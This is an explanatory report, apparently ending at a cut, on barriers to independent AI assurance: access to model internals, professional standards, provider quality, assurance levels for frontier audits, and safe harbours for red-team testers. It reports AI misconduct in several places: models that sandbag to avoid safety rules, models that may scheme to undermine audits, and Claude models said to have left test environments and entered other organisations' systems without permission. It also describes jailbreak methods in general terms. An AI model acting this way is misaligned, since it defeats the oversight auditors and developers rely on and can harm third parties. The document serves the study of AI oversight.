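# Barriers to third-party AI assurance: access to model information, professional standards and provider quality

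## What third-party AI assurance is and what holds it back

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the company that develops it, deserves trust. Examples include a statistical test of a hiring tool for racial bias and a week spent trying to get a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper on how Britain might grow a market in such services, lists firms that develop AI systems, firms that deploy them, and outside specialists as organisations that can do the work. Quality managers in older industries classify such checks by who carries them out. A developer that tests its own product carries out a first-party check, and a customer that tests a supplier's product carries out a second-party check. An organisation independent of both, known as an assurance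 provider or assessor, carries out a third-party check.

Before publishing the roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned focus groups with 35 members of the public. According to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), participants cared as much about who did the checking as about how it was done, and they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. The sample was small, but financial audits and restaurant inspections reflect the same preference for an outside check.

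One obstacle to third-party assurance is poor access to information. The developer knows what data went into the system, which tests it failed during development and what worries the engineers, but the assessor knows only what the developer chooses to share. Another obstacle is the lack of professional standards. No settled rules or qualifications establish who is competent to judge an AI system, or what the system must achieve to pass. Many buyers also pay for assurance because they lack the expertise in house, which makes it hard for them to tell a good provider from a bad one.

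### Tests, audits and certificates

An evaluation tests what a system does, with or without a standard to judge the result against. For example, an evaluation might find that a tool shortlisted 31 per cent of the women who applied, without judging whether that is acceptable. An audit is an independent check of a system, a claim or an organisation against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that the auditor must be qualified and must work systematically from evidence, which can include an organisation's records and activities as well as its technology.

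Certification is a formal statement by an organisation that a person, process, product or management system meets a standard. In accreditation, a national body checks that the organisations issuing certificates, or running tests or inspections, are competent and impartial. Britain's national body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). At the time of the roadmap, it was piloting accreditation for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This certification covers how a company manages its AI work, so neither UKAS nor the certifier has necessarily tested the product a customer is about to buy.

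### What an assessor can see

An invented example helps explain the terms used to describe access. A bank wants to buy a tool that reads CVs and decides which applicants a recruiter will see. The software vendor selling the tool built it on a general-purpose language model that it rents from a large AI developer. Before signing, the bank hires an assurance firm to find out whether the tool treats applicants fairly.

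With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. She might write 400 CVs of similar quality, put names common in one ethnic group on half and names common in another on the rest, and count how many of each the tool shortlists. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this level of access, because it produces concrete evidence about the actual system. A vendor's documents, by contrast, might describe how the designers intended the tool to work, or how an earlier version worked.

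Grey-box access adds a view of some internals, such as output probabilities or reasoning traces (the intermediate text that some models write before they answer). Suppose the tool rejects two similar applicants, but the underlying model gave one a 48 per cent chance of being a good match and the other 30 per cent. An assessor would see that difference in the probabilities but not in the yes-or-no output. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that such numbers also reduce the random variation in test results.

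White-box access lets the assessor inspect and experiment with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity as it runs. She could look for a pattern of activity that correlates with an applicant's ethnicity even when the ethnicity isn't stated on the CV, suppress that pattern, and check whether the scores change.

Outside-the-box information consists of data, code, documents, internal test results and interviews with staff. The assessor might read the past hiring decisions the vendor used to tune its tool and find that they came from a firm that had hardly ever hired anyone over fifty. Brundage and colleagues treat black-, grey- and white-box access as levels that each include the one before, and keep outside-the-box information separate. An assessor with full access to the weights may still not know how the vendor handles complaints.

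Researchers define these levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues allow reasoning traces under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count them as grey-box. Custom fine-tuning, which means training the model further to see what it can be made to do, is white-box access for Charnock and colleagues but outside-the-box for Brundage and colleagues. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after something has gone wrong, defines grey-box access by what the investigator holds: logs, prompts and records of the system in use, but no weights or training data. Its typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys somebody else's model, as the bank's vendor does. A contract that promises "grey-box access" therefore leaves much unclear unless it lists what that access includes.

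The first two schemes both derive from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Charnock and colleagues also insist on considering the assessor's time, which the box metaphor leaves out. An assessor with three weeks can design tests for the system at hand, debug them and run them again, while one with three days will probably run whatever tests she already had.

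### How the bank's check could go wrong

Suppose the vendor agrees to black-box testing but caps it at 400 CVs and refuses to share training data, saying it is a trade secret. The tool shortlists 62 of the 200 CVs with one set of names (31 per cent) and 54 of the 200 with the other (27 per cent). With samples this small, the margin of error on the gap is about nine percentage points either way, so the four-point gap could be due to bias or chance. If the assessor had been able to send 5,000 CVs in each group, the margin would have been under two points and the same gap would have been hard to attribute to chance.

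She asks the vendor for the underlying probabilities, which might settle the matter with the CVs she has, but the vendor declines. She then asks about the weights, but those belong to the AI developer, which has no contract with the bank and little reason to help. Her report accurately concludes that she found no statistically significant evidence of discrimination, but the bank learns almost nothing from it about whether the system discriminates.

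If the vendor relents and she runs the large test and finds that the gap is real, somebody still has to decide whether it is too big. One assurance firm might pass any tool whose lower shortlisting rate is at least four fifths of the higher one. This tool would pass, because 27 is 87 per cent of 31. Another firm might fail it because the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Both could call their reports bias audits. Without an agreed standard, neither firm has to look at age or disability as well, or check whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job. There is also no agreement on what the person who signs the report should know, even though a strong statistician who doesn't know employment law could miss as much as a lawyer who cannot read code.

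The bank's own difficulty began before any testing, when it chose the firm. It had bids of £15,000 and £60,000. Both promised an independent bias audit and listed staff with certificates in AI governance. The more expensive firm wanted thousands of test CVs and a look at the training data, while the cheaper one would accept whatever access the vendor allowed. Nobody at the bank could judge which plan was sound, so it chose on price. The obstacles reinforce one another here, because the access a careful assessor asks for makes the audit slower and more expensive, and a buyer who cannot recognise quality has little reason to pay for it.

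### The UK government's diagnosis

The bank is fictional, but the UK government found much the same problems in the real market. Its September 2025 roadmap lists four barriers to third-party assurance: quality, skills, information access and innovation.

The roadmap finds that the worth of existing certificates of competence in AI assurance is hard to establish, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them. Technical standards for AI systems, and for the people who check them, are still being developed. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum study as finding that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. DSIT's earlier paper describes this finding more precisely, giving 38 per cent as the share of tools that mention, recommend or incorporate a problematic metric. Mentioning a bad metric is less serious than relying on one, so the figure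 is weaker evidence of bad tools than the roadmap's wording suggests.

Skills are a barrier partly because assurance draws on several fields. Staff are likely to need some mix of machine learning, law, governance and knowledge of standards, and providers told the government they had trouble finding people with the full range. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms train their AI auditors in house because available courses are of little practical use to auditors and the relevant ones are expensive. It also found that auditors must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society, which purely technical training would not cover.

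The roadmap gives several reasons why firms withhold information from assessors, only some of which involve secrecy. Companies worry about sharing commercially confidential material such as training data. Some put releasing the product ahead of helping the assessor, or do not realise what risks their systems pose. Others do not know what an assessor needs, and fear that sharing too much would expose their systems to security or privacy problems. Some could not provide the information even if they wanted to, because they never set up a way to record and retrieve information about their own systems. Better confidentiality agreements would help with concerns about commercial secrets, but would not help firms that lack these records.

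The innovation barrier is the difficulty of developing assurance methods that do not exist yet. New AI capabilities need new kinds of test, but outside firms see little of how developers build their systems, investors have little market incentive to fund the research, and Britain has few forums where developers and assessors can work on it together. The government's response prioritises building an AI assurance profession and includes an £11 million fund for new methods.

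The same roadmap presents assurance as a growth industry. It counts over 524 companies in the UK market, which employ an estimated 12,500 people and contributed about £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in to produce it) in 2024. It projects that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removes barriers to wider AI adoption. DSIT's paper, published ten months earlier, put the 2035 figure at £6.53 billion, assuming growth continued at about the rate of the previous five years. From the 2024 base, the older projection implies growth of roughly 18 per cent a year over eleven years, and the newer one about 30 per cent. The larger figure is best read as an estimate of what might happen if policy succeeds.

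Nor do the headline figures measure independent assurance. DSIT's breakdown of the 524 firms is as follows.

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms that sell assurance among other things | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

The largest group consists of the companies that make AI. DSIT suggests a reason, which is that developers can see into the systems and outsiders cannot. If so, the access barrier has already shaped who is in the business. The 84 specialists, mostly very small companies, account for £0.36 billion of the total, and the roadmap concedes that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. (It also gives a count of 161 UK-based assurance firms without reconciling it with the 524. Perhaps the larger figure includes foreign firms that sell in Britain.)

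### Assessing the most capable models

Assurance of frontier AI has fewer clients and higher stakes than the rest of the market. Brundage and colleagues surveyed third-party assessment of these systems as it stood in December 2025, defining frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Several of them work for the assessors the paper describes, and they drew on their own experience where they lacked published sources. The survey is therefore well informed, but it is also partly a complaint by interested parties. It covers seven dimensions: access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, reporting, and scale together with independence. Practice has since changed on some of them.

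The survey found that most evaluators had the same access as any paying customer, sending queries through a public interface and reading the responses. A few organisations got more, including METR (a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models), Apollo Research (which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI), and the British and American government institutes. Even they got only some reasoning traces, a few internal documents, versions of a model trained to refuse less and, in one case, an interview with a member of staff. Routine technical problems made testing harder still. Developers set very low query limits, updated models halfway through a test, or swapped in a weaker model at busy times without telling anyone.

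Access is no longer "mostly black-box" for the best-placed assessors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot from mid-February to mid-March 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces. In October and November, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that selected assessors would work inside the companies. These arrangements are between a few developers and a few trusted organisations, so they provide little evidence about anyone else's access.

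A shortage of time and money was the main limit on rigour. Assessors seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days; Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Assessors also had a fraction of the developers' staff and computing power. The testing methods have weaknesses too. Questions from a published benchmark can leak into a model's training data, so a high score can reflect memorised answers. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into failing, depends heavily on the testers' skill, and a system may be capable of worse behaviour than any tester finds.

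Standardisation had barely begun. Developers and evaluators negotiated confidential contracts one at a time, and regulators and the public rarely saw the terms on scope, access or publication. A group of evaluators had just produced AEF-1, a first statement of minimum conditions. By mid-2026 some contract restrictions were at least visible to readers, though still in place. METR (2026) opens its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

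The survey describes most assessments as snapshots. An evaluator tested one version of a model, the company then changed it, and nobody knew how long the findings stayed valid. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version shortly before its release, although some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. METR's (2026) review of part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February also shows some progress. METR published an original review and then an updated one, and undertook to revise it again if Anthropic's changes materially affected its opinion. This is still periodic review of a document, well short of the continuous, partly automated monitoring that Brundage and colleagues want.

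The same review found that at the end of 2025 assessors looked overwhelmingly at models and hardly examined the companies that develop them, including how managers make safety decisions, what controls catch a customer who splits a harmful task across several accounts, and whether staff feel able to raise concerns. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. METR's early-2026 pilot examined the risks from AI agents that developers use in their own operations, which extends assessment beyond products on sale.

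Developers reported little publicly about third-party evaluations. Their system cards, which describe a new model's properties and risks, often mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms and left out their methods. Google DeepMind frequently referred to third-party testing without naming the testers. METR's more recent reports state what the developer was entitled to remove, which is an improvement, though the amount removed can be large. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

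The scale and independence of third-party assessment depended on developers' willingness to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of a Chinese system before its release. They estimated that a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on assessing frontier AI, and observed that evaluators who will need access to a developer's next model have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Meta's involvement in the 2026 pilot broadened participation somewhat, and companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge does not settle which assessor a company picks or what it lets the assessor see.

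## The case for giving assessors deep access

The assessor in the bank example knew how to measure a gap in shortlisting rates, but she failed because the vendor limited her queries and withheld almost everything else. People who put access first consider her position typical. They say better training or a clearer standard would not have helped, because she had too little evidence to apply either to. Casper and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view. They wrote in early 2024, when outside assessors of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, only black-box access and a few documents. They argue that an audit's worth depends on the access behind it, and that deep access is necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient.

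### What black-box tests cannot establish

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could test, so an assessor has to guess which ones matter, and her results depend on those guesses. Some failures appear only on inputs she is unlikely to try. A backdoor, for example, is a flaw planted during training that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input. An assessor who doesn't know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong. She can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but she can't rule out failures with any finite number of queries unless she makes further assumptions about the system.

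Good test results can also be misleading. A hiring tool might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination but still reason in a biased way that shows up with other applicants. A developer who learns what the test contains can train the system to handle those cases well without fixing the underlying flaw. Outsiders also cannot tell which part of a product produced a given behaviour. Many products filter a model's inputs and outputs. When a chatbot declines to describe how to make a nerve agent, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the request or the answer. An assessor needs to know which happened to judge what the product would do if the filter failed.

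Assessors with only black-box access also struggle to explain a model's decisions. In the European Union, people harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation. Assessors can change one detail of an input, such as a CV, and see whether the decision changes, but according to the research that Casper and colleagues review, such methods often fail to identify the real cause. They can also ask the model to explain itself, but the reasons language models give tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

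### What the internals and the paperwork add

An assessor who has the weights can build much stronger tests. She can calculate a gradient, which measures how a small change to each part of an input would push the system towards failure. She then changes the input in that direction, recalculates and repeats. Without the gradient, she has to use trial and error. The technique works especially well on systems that read images, because the brightness of a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Attacks on language models need workarounds because words can't be changed so gradually, and researchers have found several.

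Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box attacks. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models in 2023, by computing them on an openly available model and then trying them on the closed ones. Other black-box methods estimate the gradient from a huge number of queries, although the developer could easily supply the exact values. Gradient-based attacks also reveal a different kind of failure, since they often consist of gibberish-looking strings that no human tester would think to type. Prompts written by people are still among the most effective ways to break a language model, however, and the paper recommends combining the two approaches.

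White-box access also lets the assessor look for causes. The paper's example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose she worries that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. With queries alone, she can only collect answers and see whether they look slanted. With access to the model's internal activity, she can train a simple classifier to detect from it whether the user has revealed himself to be a conservative or a liberal. If the classifier can't do this, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, and so is unlikely to pander to them. This is evidence that the failure is absent, which is hard to get from queries, but it isn't proof, because the classifier may just be poor. According to the paper, these methods are imperfect, and researchers have fully worked out the internal mechanisms only of networks that do simple tasks.

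Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but does not normally show. Developers train models to withhold dangerous knowledge, but this training often suppresses the knowledge without removing it. Several research groups have found that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo a model's safety training almost entirely. An assessor who can fine-tune the model can therefore find out what it would do for someone who had stolen it. The research group ARC made a related argument to the US government, saying that auditors should have the resources to simulate the access of a thief who had the model's weights. The argument appears in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency.

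Outside-the-box information makes all of this work faster and better targeted. A fine-tuning test needs code and settings that may take weeks or months to get right, and the developer already has them. Assessors can use the developer's own test results to see which questions are still unanswered. If they learn that an unrepresentative group supplied the human judgements used in training, they know which biases to look for. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal reports show what the developer knew about a problem and what it did next, so an assessor can trace a fault to a decision. Casper and colleagues expect some developers to take fewer risks if they know an assessor will read these reports.

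### Stating the access behind a finding

An assessor who reports that she "found no dangerous capabilities" may have spent three days querying the model or three months working with its weights. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude that readers cannot properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. In practice, every audit report would have to state both. AEF-1, the evaluators' minimum conditions, partly addresses this because, according to Brundage and colleagues, its coverage includes limits on access.

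Deep access matters because a weak audit can be worse than none. It can falsely reassure regulators and the public, and it lets a company advertise safety work it hasn't done. Casper and colleagues also feared that black-box auditing would become the norm by default. They cited Google, which told the European Union in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Developers also object that deep access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

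NTIA was more selective, holding that the access an audit needs depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a system has produced unlawfully discriminatory results. The bank's case supports this up to a point. Ten thousand test CVs would have settled whether the tool favoured one set of names, but wouldn't have shown why, or how the tool treats applicants unlike those on the test CVs. NTIA's position is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, provided the auditor doesn't claim more than the test supports. Their paper surveys what each kind of access makes possible. Unlike some later experiments, it does not compare assessors who had different access to the same system.

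### Why the whole company needs an audit

Brundage and colleagues extend the argument for deep access from the model to the company that develops it. An audit can be right about what it examined and still give readers the wrong idea of the risk if it treats one part of a company, or a simplified picture of it, as enough to judge the whole. They call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

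The first is portfolio blindness. Suppose an assessor examines a company's public chatbot and finds it well controlled, but the company also runs an internal agent with much broader permissions and has given one customer a version with looser safeguards. The finding about the chatbot is true, but it provides little evidence about the riskier systems.

Configuration drift occurs when the system around a model changes but the model itself does not. Suppose the assessor tests a chatbot in March, and in April the company lets it run code and relaxes one of its filters. The weights are identical, so the company can truthfully say that an outsider tested this model, even though users can now do different things with it.

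The third error is to assume that safe parts make a safe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat and still contribute to harm inside an agent that breaks a long task into dozens of harmless-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls may make a worrying model fairly safe to use.

Boundary mismatch is a security problem because a company may defend its public interface well, with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring, while leaving the servers that store its weights more exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

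To avoid such errors, they want a lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems with evidence about computing hardware and governance. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a company that can't account for some of its capacity may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding a model. Governance evidence helps the auditor decide how far to trust everything else. For example, she can better judge a safety document if she knows who wrote it and whether that person was under pressure to approve a release.

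The proposal helps ordinary commercial buyers only indirectly, because it covers developers of frontier AI and leaves out companies that merely build products on their models, such as the vendor of the bank's CV tool. The paper does argue that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. The bank's assessor could not have arranged an audit of the model herself.

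### Four levels of assurance

Auditing a whole company in depth is expensive, and not every question justifies it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. Brundage and colleagues estimated the dates below in January 2026, and the last two assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

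| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit can detect | What it could still miss | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, plus reasoning traces, output probabilities and some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already achievable |
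| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff do not follow | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers | Possibly early 2027 |
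| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, short-notice inspections of buildings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own private tests, do some red-teaming, read what the company gives them and interview key staff about who reports to whom. They take the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that the auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

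An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. She looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to avoid triggering a safety rule. She also compares the company's written release procedure with records of actual decisions and what staff tell her.

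At AAL-3, the audit becomes ongoing oversight. Automated tools monitor for changes in the models and unexplained use of computing power, and auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the audited company must provide the funding. AAL-4 draws on arms control. Several teams with no shared dependencies check one another's conclusions, inspectors arrive unannounced, and engineers take sample chips apart to look for tampering. This level is intended for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

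The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because only the upper two levels are designed to catch a company that is actively deceiving the auditor. The lower two can catch mistakes and carelessness, but they assume no such deception. Higher levels also cost more. The paper's estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels.

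They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Full white-box access appears only at AAL-3. The recommended minimum falls well short of what the 2024 paper called rigorous, even though Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers. The later one states that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Supporters of deep access are evidently willing to start with shallower access, as long as the report discloses this.

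### The objection that the top levels do not exist yet

A sceptic could reply that the most valuable part of this framework is hypothetical. Brundage and colleagues largely agree, calling AAL-3 at least very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 infeasible.

An auditor who wants to rule out deception has to know that nobody has left out anything important. Very small actions, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences, and it is hard to prove that nobody has taken them. Monitoring is also difficult, because a system can change almost instantly after the auditor has checked it. Secrecy makes both problems worse, because the information that would convince a suspicious outsider is often what a company most needs to protect.

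The paper recommends starting with existing methods and funding research on the rest. Companies could pay bounties to whistleblowers, screen auditors as strictly as their own staff, and divide sensitive material among several auditors so that no one person holds it all. They could also let auditors work inside the company with the access of an employee, as American bank and nuclear regulators do. The embedded assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 are similar, but AAL-3 requires the authority to examine anything the assessor chooses, which an embedded assessor with an agreed scope lacks.

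The research agenda is more speculative. It includes proof of training, a set of techniques for checking that a company used its computing power to train the models it says it trained. It also includes zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods a company could use to prove a statement about its system, such as that it meets a fairness criterion, without revealing anything else. These proofs still take too much computation to be practical at scale. A trial of mutually confidential testing with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute worked, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund this work, and they want the leading companies to begin AAL-3 pilots before the methods are complete.

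This is a reasonable plan, but it doesn't remove the objection. Until someone carries out a successful AAL-3 audit, the framework is mainly useful for keeping readers from mistaking a limited audit for a strong one. Its developers also note that delay could make auditing harder. In January 2026, they thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. After that, an auditor would have to allow for deception by the system as well as by the company.

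### Protecting testers who have no contract

All these proposals assume that the developer has invited the assessor in. Much testing comes from academics, journalists and hobbyists who open an account, and many of them fear losing it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers. The terms of service of popular systems prohibited much of what a safety tester does, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. The companies could close an account without giving a reason, and could sue.

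The paper reports that, as far as its authors knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. The paper also reports that researchers choose milder topics to avoid trouble, or share their findings only with close contacts. This evidence shows that the problem exists but is too thin to show how common it is. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, a sample they admit is skewed, and the paper withholds most details of the suspensions to protect the people involved.

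Some developers had already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws. Longpre and colleagues found that these promises mostly covered traditional problems such as account break-ins, and that Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises their finding that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection.

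The paper proposes two voluntary commitments for developers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules, including reporting flaws promptly, leaving other people's data alone, and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise would cover two American laws in particular: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which deals with getting round technical locks on copyrighted works. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore any that it closed by mistake.

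One worry is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The paper's answer is that legal protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder, because the company has to decide while the testing is going on. The paper suggests letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers and give them access through the institution's own account, with the institution answerable for misuse. Companies unwilling to do that could offer an open appeals process. Neither the legal protection nor the account protection would shield anyone from criminal charges, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images, even for research.

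Safe harbours would let more people test a system without giving any of them deeper access to it. Safe harbours could also matter to contracted auditors. Brundage and colleagues worry that small audit firms will turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. They support targeted protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against rules under which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

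The proposal has had some effect. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, although the scope remained ambiguous. About 350 researchers co-signed an open letter asking for similar protections, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk with the same title as the paper. The legal route has been less successful, as the US Copyright Office refused in October 2024 to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who said the decision was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The law firm note OlarteMoure's *AI security research under DMCA* adds that the Office thought an exemption would not solve the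 problems identified in the petition. This is consistent with the complaint in the 2024 paper, since a copyright exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

The most direct descendant of the proposal is a standard safe harbour for AI research that HackerOne launched in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne is a business that runs programmes rewarding outsiders for finding flaws in companies' software. A company that adopts the safe harbour agrees not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim against them. The announced commitments do not include keeping researchers' accounts open. The framework is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

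The same month, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI chose who joined its testing network and what work to commission from them, in some cases as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy supported researchers' right to publish the flaws they found, but asked them to coordinate the timing with the company. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

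## The case for limited and negotiated access

The vendor in the bank example withheld its training data as a trade secret, but it may have had better reasons. The data were past hiring decisions about real people, who had not agreed to let an outside assessor read their applications. The vendor may have promised confidentiality to the employer that supplied the data. The assurance firm might also later work for a rival vendor. Supporters of limited access argue that such risks are common, and that the developer should negotiate access with each assessor because it knows the most about these risks.

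### Reasons that concern public safety

A company can't recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, and whoever holds the copy can run it without the company's safeguards. Each outside organisation that holds the weights gives thieves another target. Most of Britain's specialist assurance firms are very small and unlikely to match a large developer's security, and even large developers have lost research to theft. The US government also treats the strongest models as sensitive. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market with export controls, then worked with the company on security before making them available.

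Testing can itself cause harm. To find out the worst a model could do, an assessor often needs a version with fewer safeguards and must contain it while it runs. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. A small assessor with the same models would probably find them at least as hard to contain.

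Some findings are dangerous to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. The testers then built software that reused the pattern automatically, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Publishing the pattern and the software would give criminals a working tool. Giving assessors access can also compromise users' privacy. An assessor who wanted to know how a chatbot treats suicidal users would learn most from real conversations, which those users probably thought were private.

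Most of these dangers arise when information reaches the public, so they are a stronger reason to edit the published report than to withhold information from the assessor. An assessor can study an attack and omit the instructions for carrying it out from the report. Model weights are an exception because the danger begins as soon as an outsider holds a copy, though keeping them on the developer's own servers during the assessment reduces it.

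### Reasons that concern commercial advantage

A developer may spend years finding out which data and training methods work. A rival that learned this could catch up for a fraction of the cost, and a rival with enough reasoning traces from the developer's model could train its own model to imitate them. Information could plausibly leak through assessors because they work for competing developers and their staff change jobs.

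The loss would fall mainly on the company. It could also hurt the public if companies then invested less in research. Some American politicians worry about losing ground to China as well. In May 2026 President Trump called off a signing event for an order on voluntary government review of new models. He disliked the draft and, as Fortune (2026) reported, did not want to endanger the American lead. He later signed a revised order.

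Deep access also takes time from the engineers who understand the system, often in the busy weeks before a release. NTIA thought black-box tests could sometimes be enough, and where they are, handing over the model weights as well adds expense and risk for little gain.

Outsiders often can't tell which kind of reason is behind a refusal. In August 2026 the White House went through a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but did not publish it. Fortune could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else. A developer can present a commercial secret as a safety matter, and some information is both. Model weights, for example, are among a company's most valuable assets and also the most dangerous thing it could lose.

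### Why the methods may be too young for law

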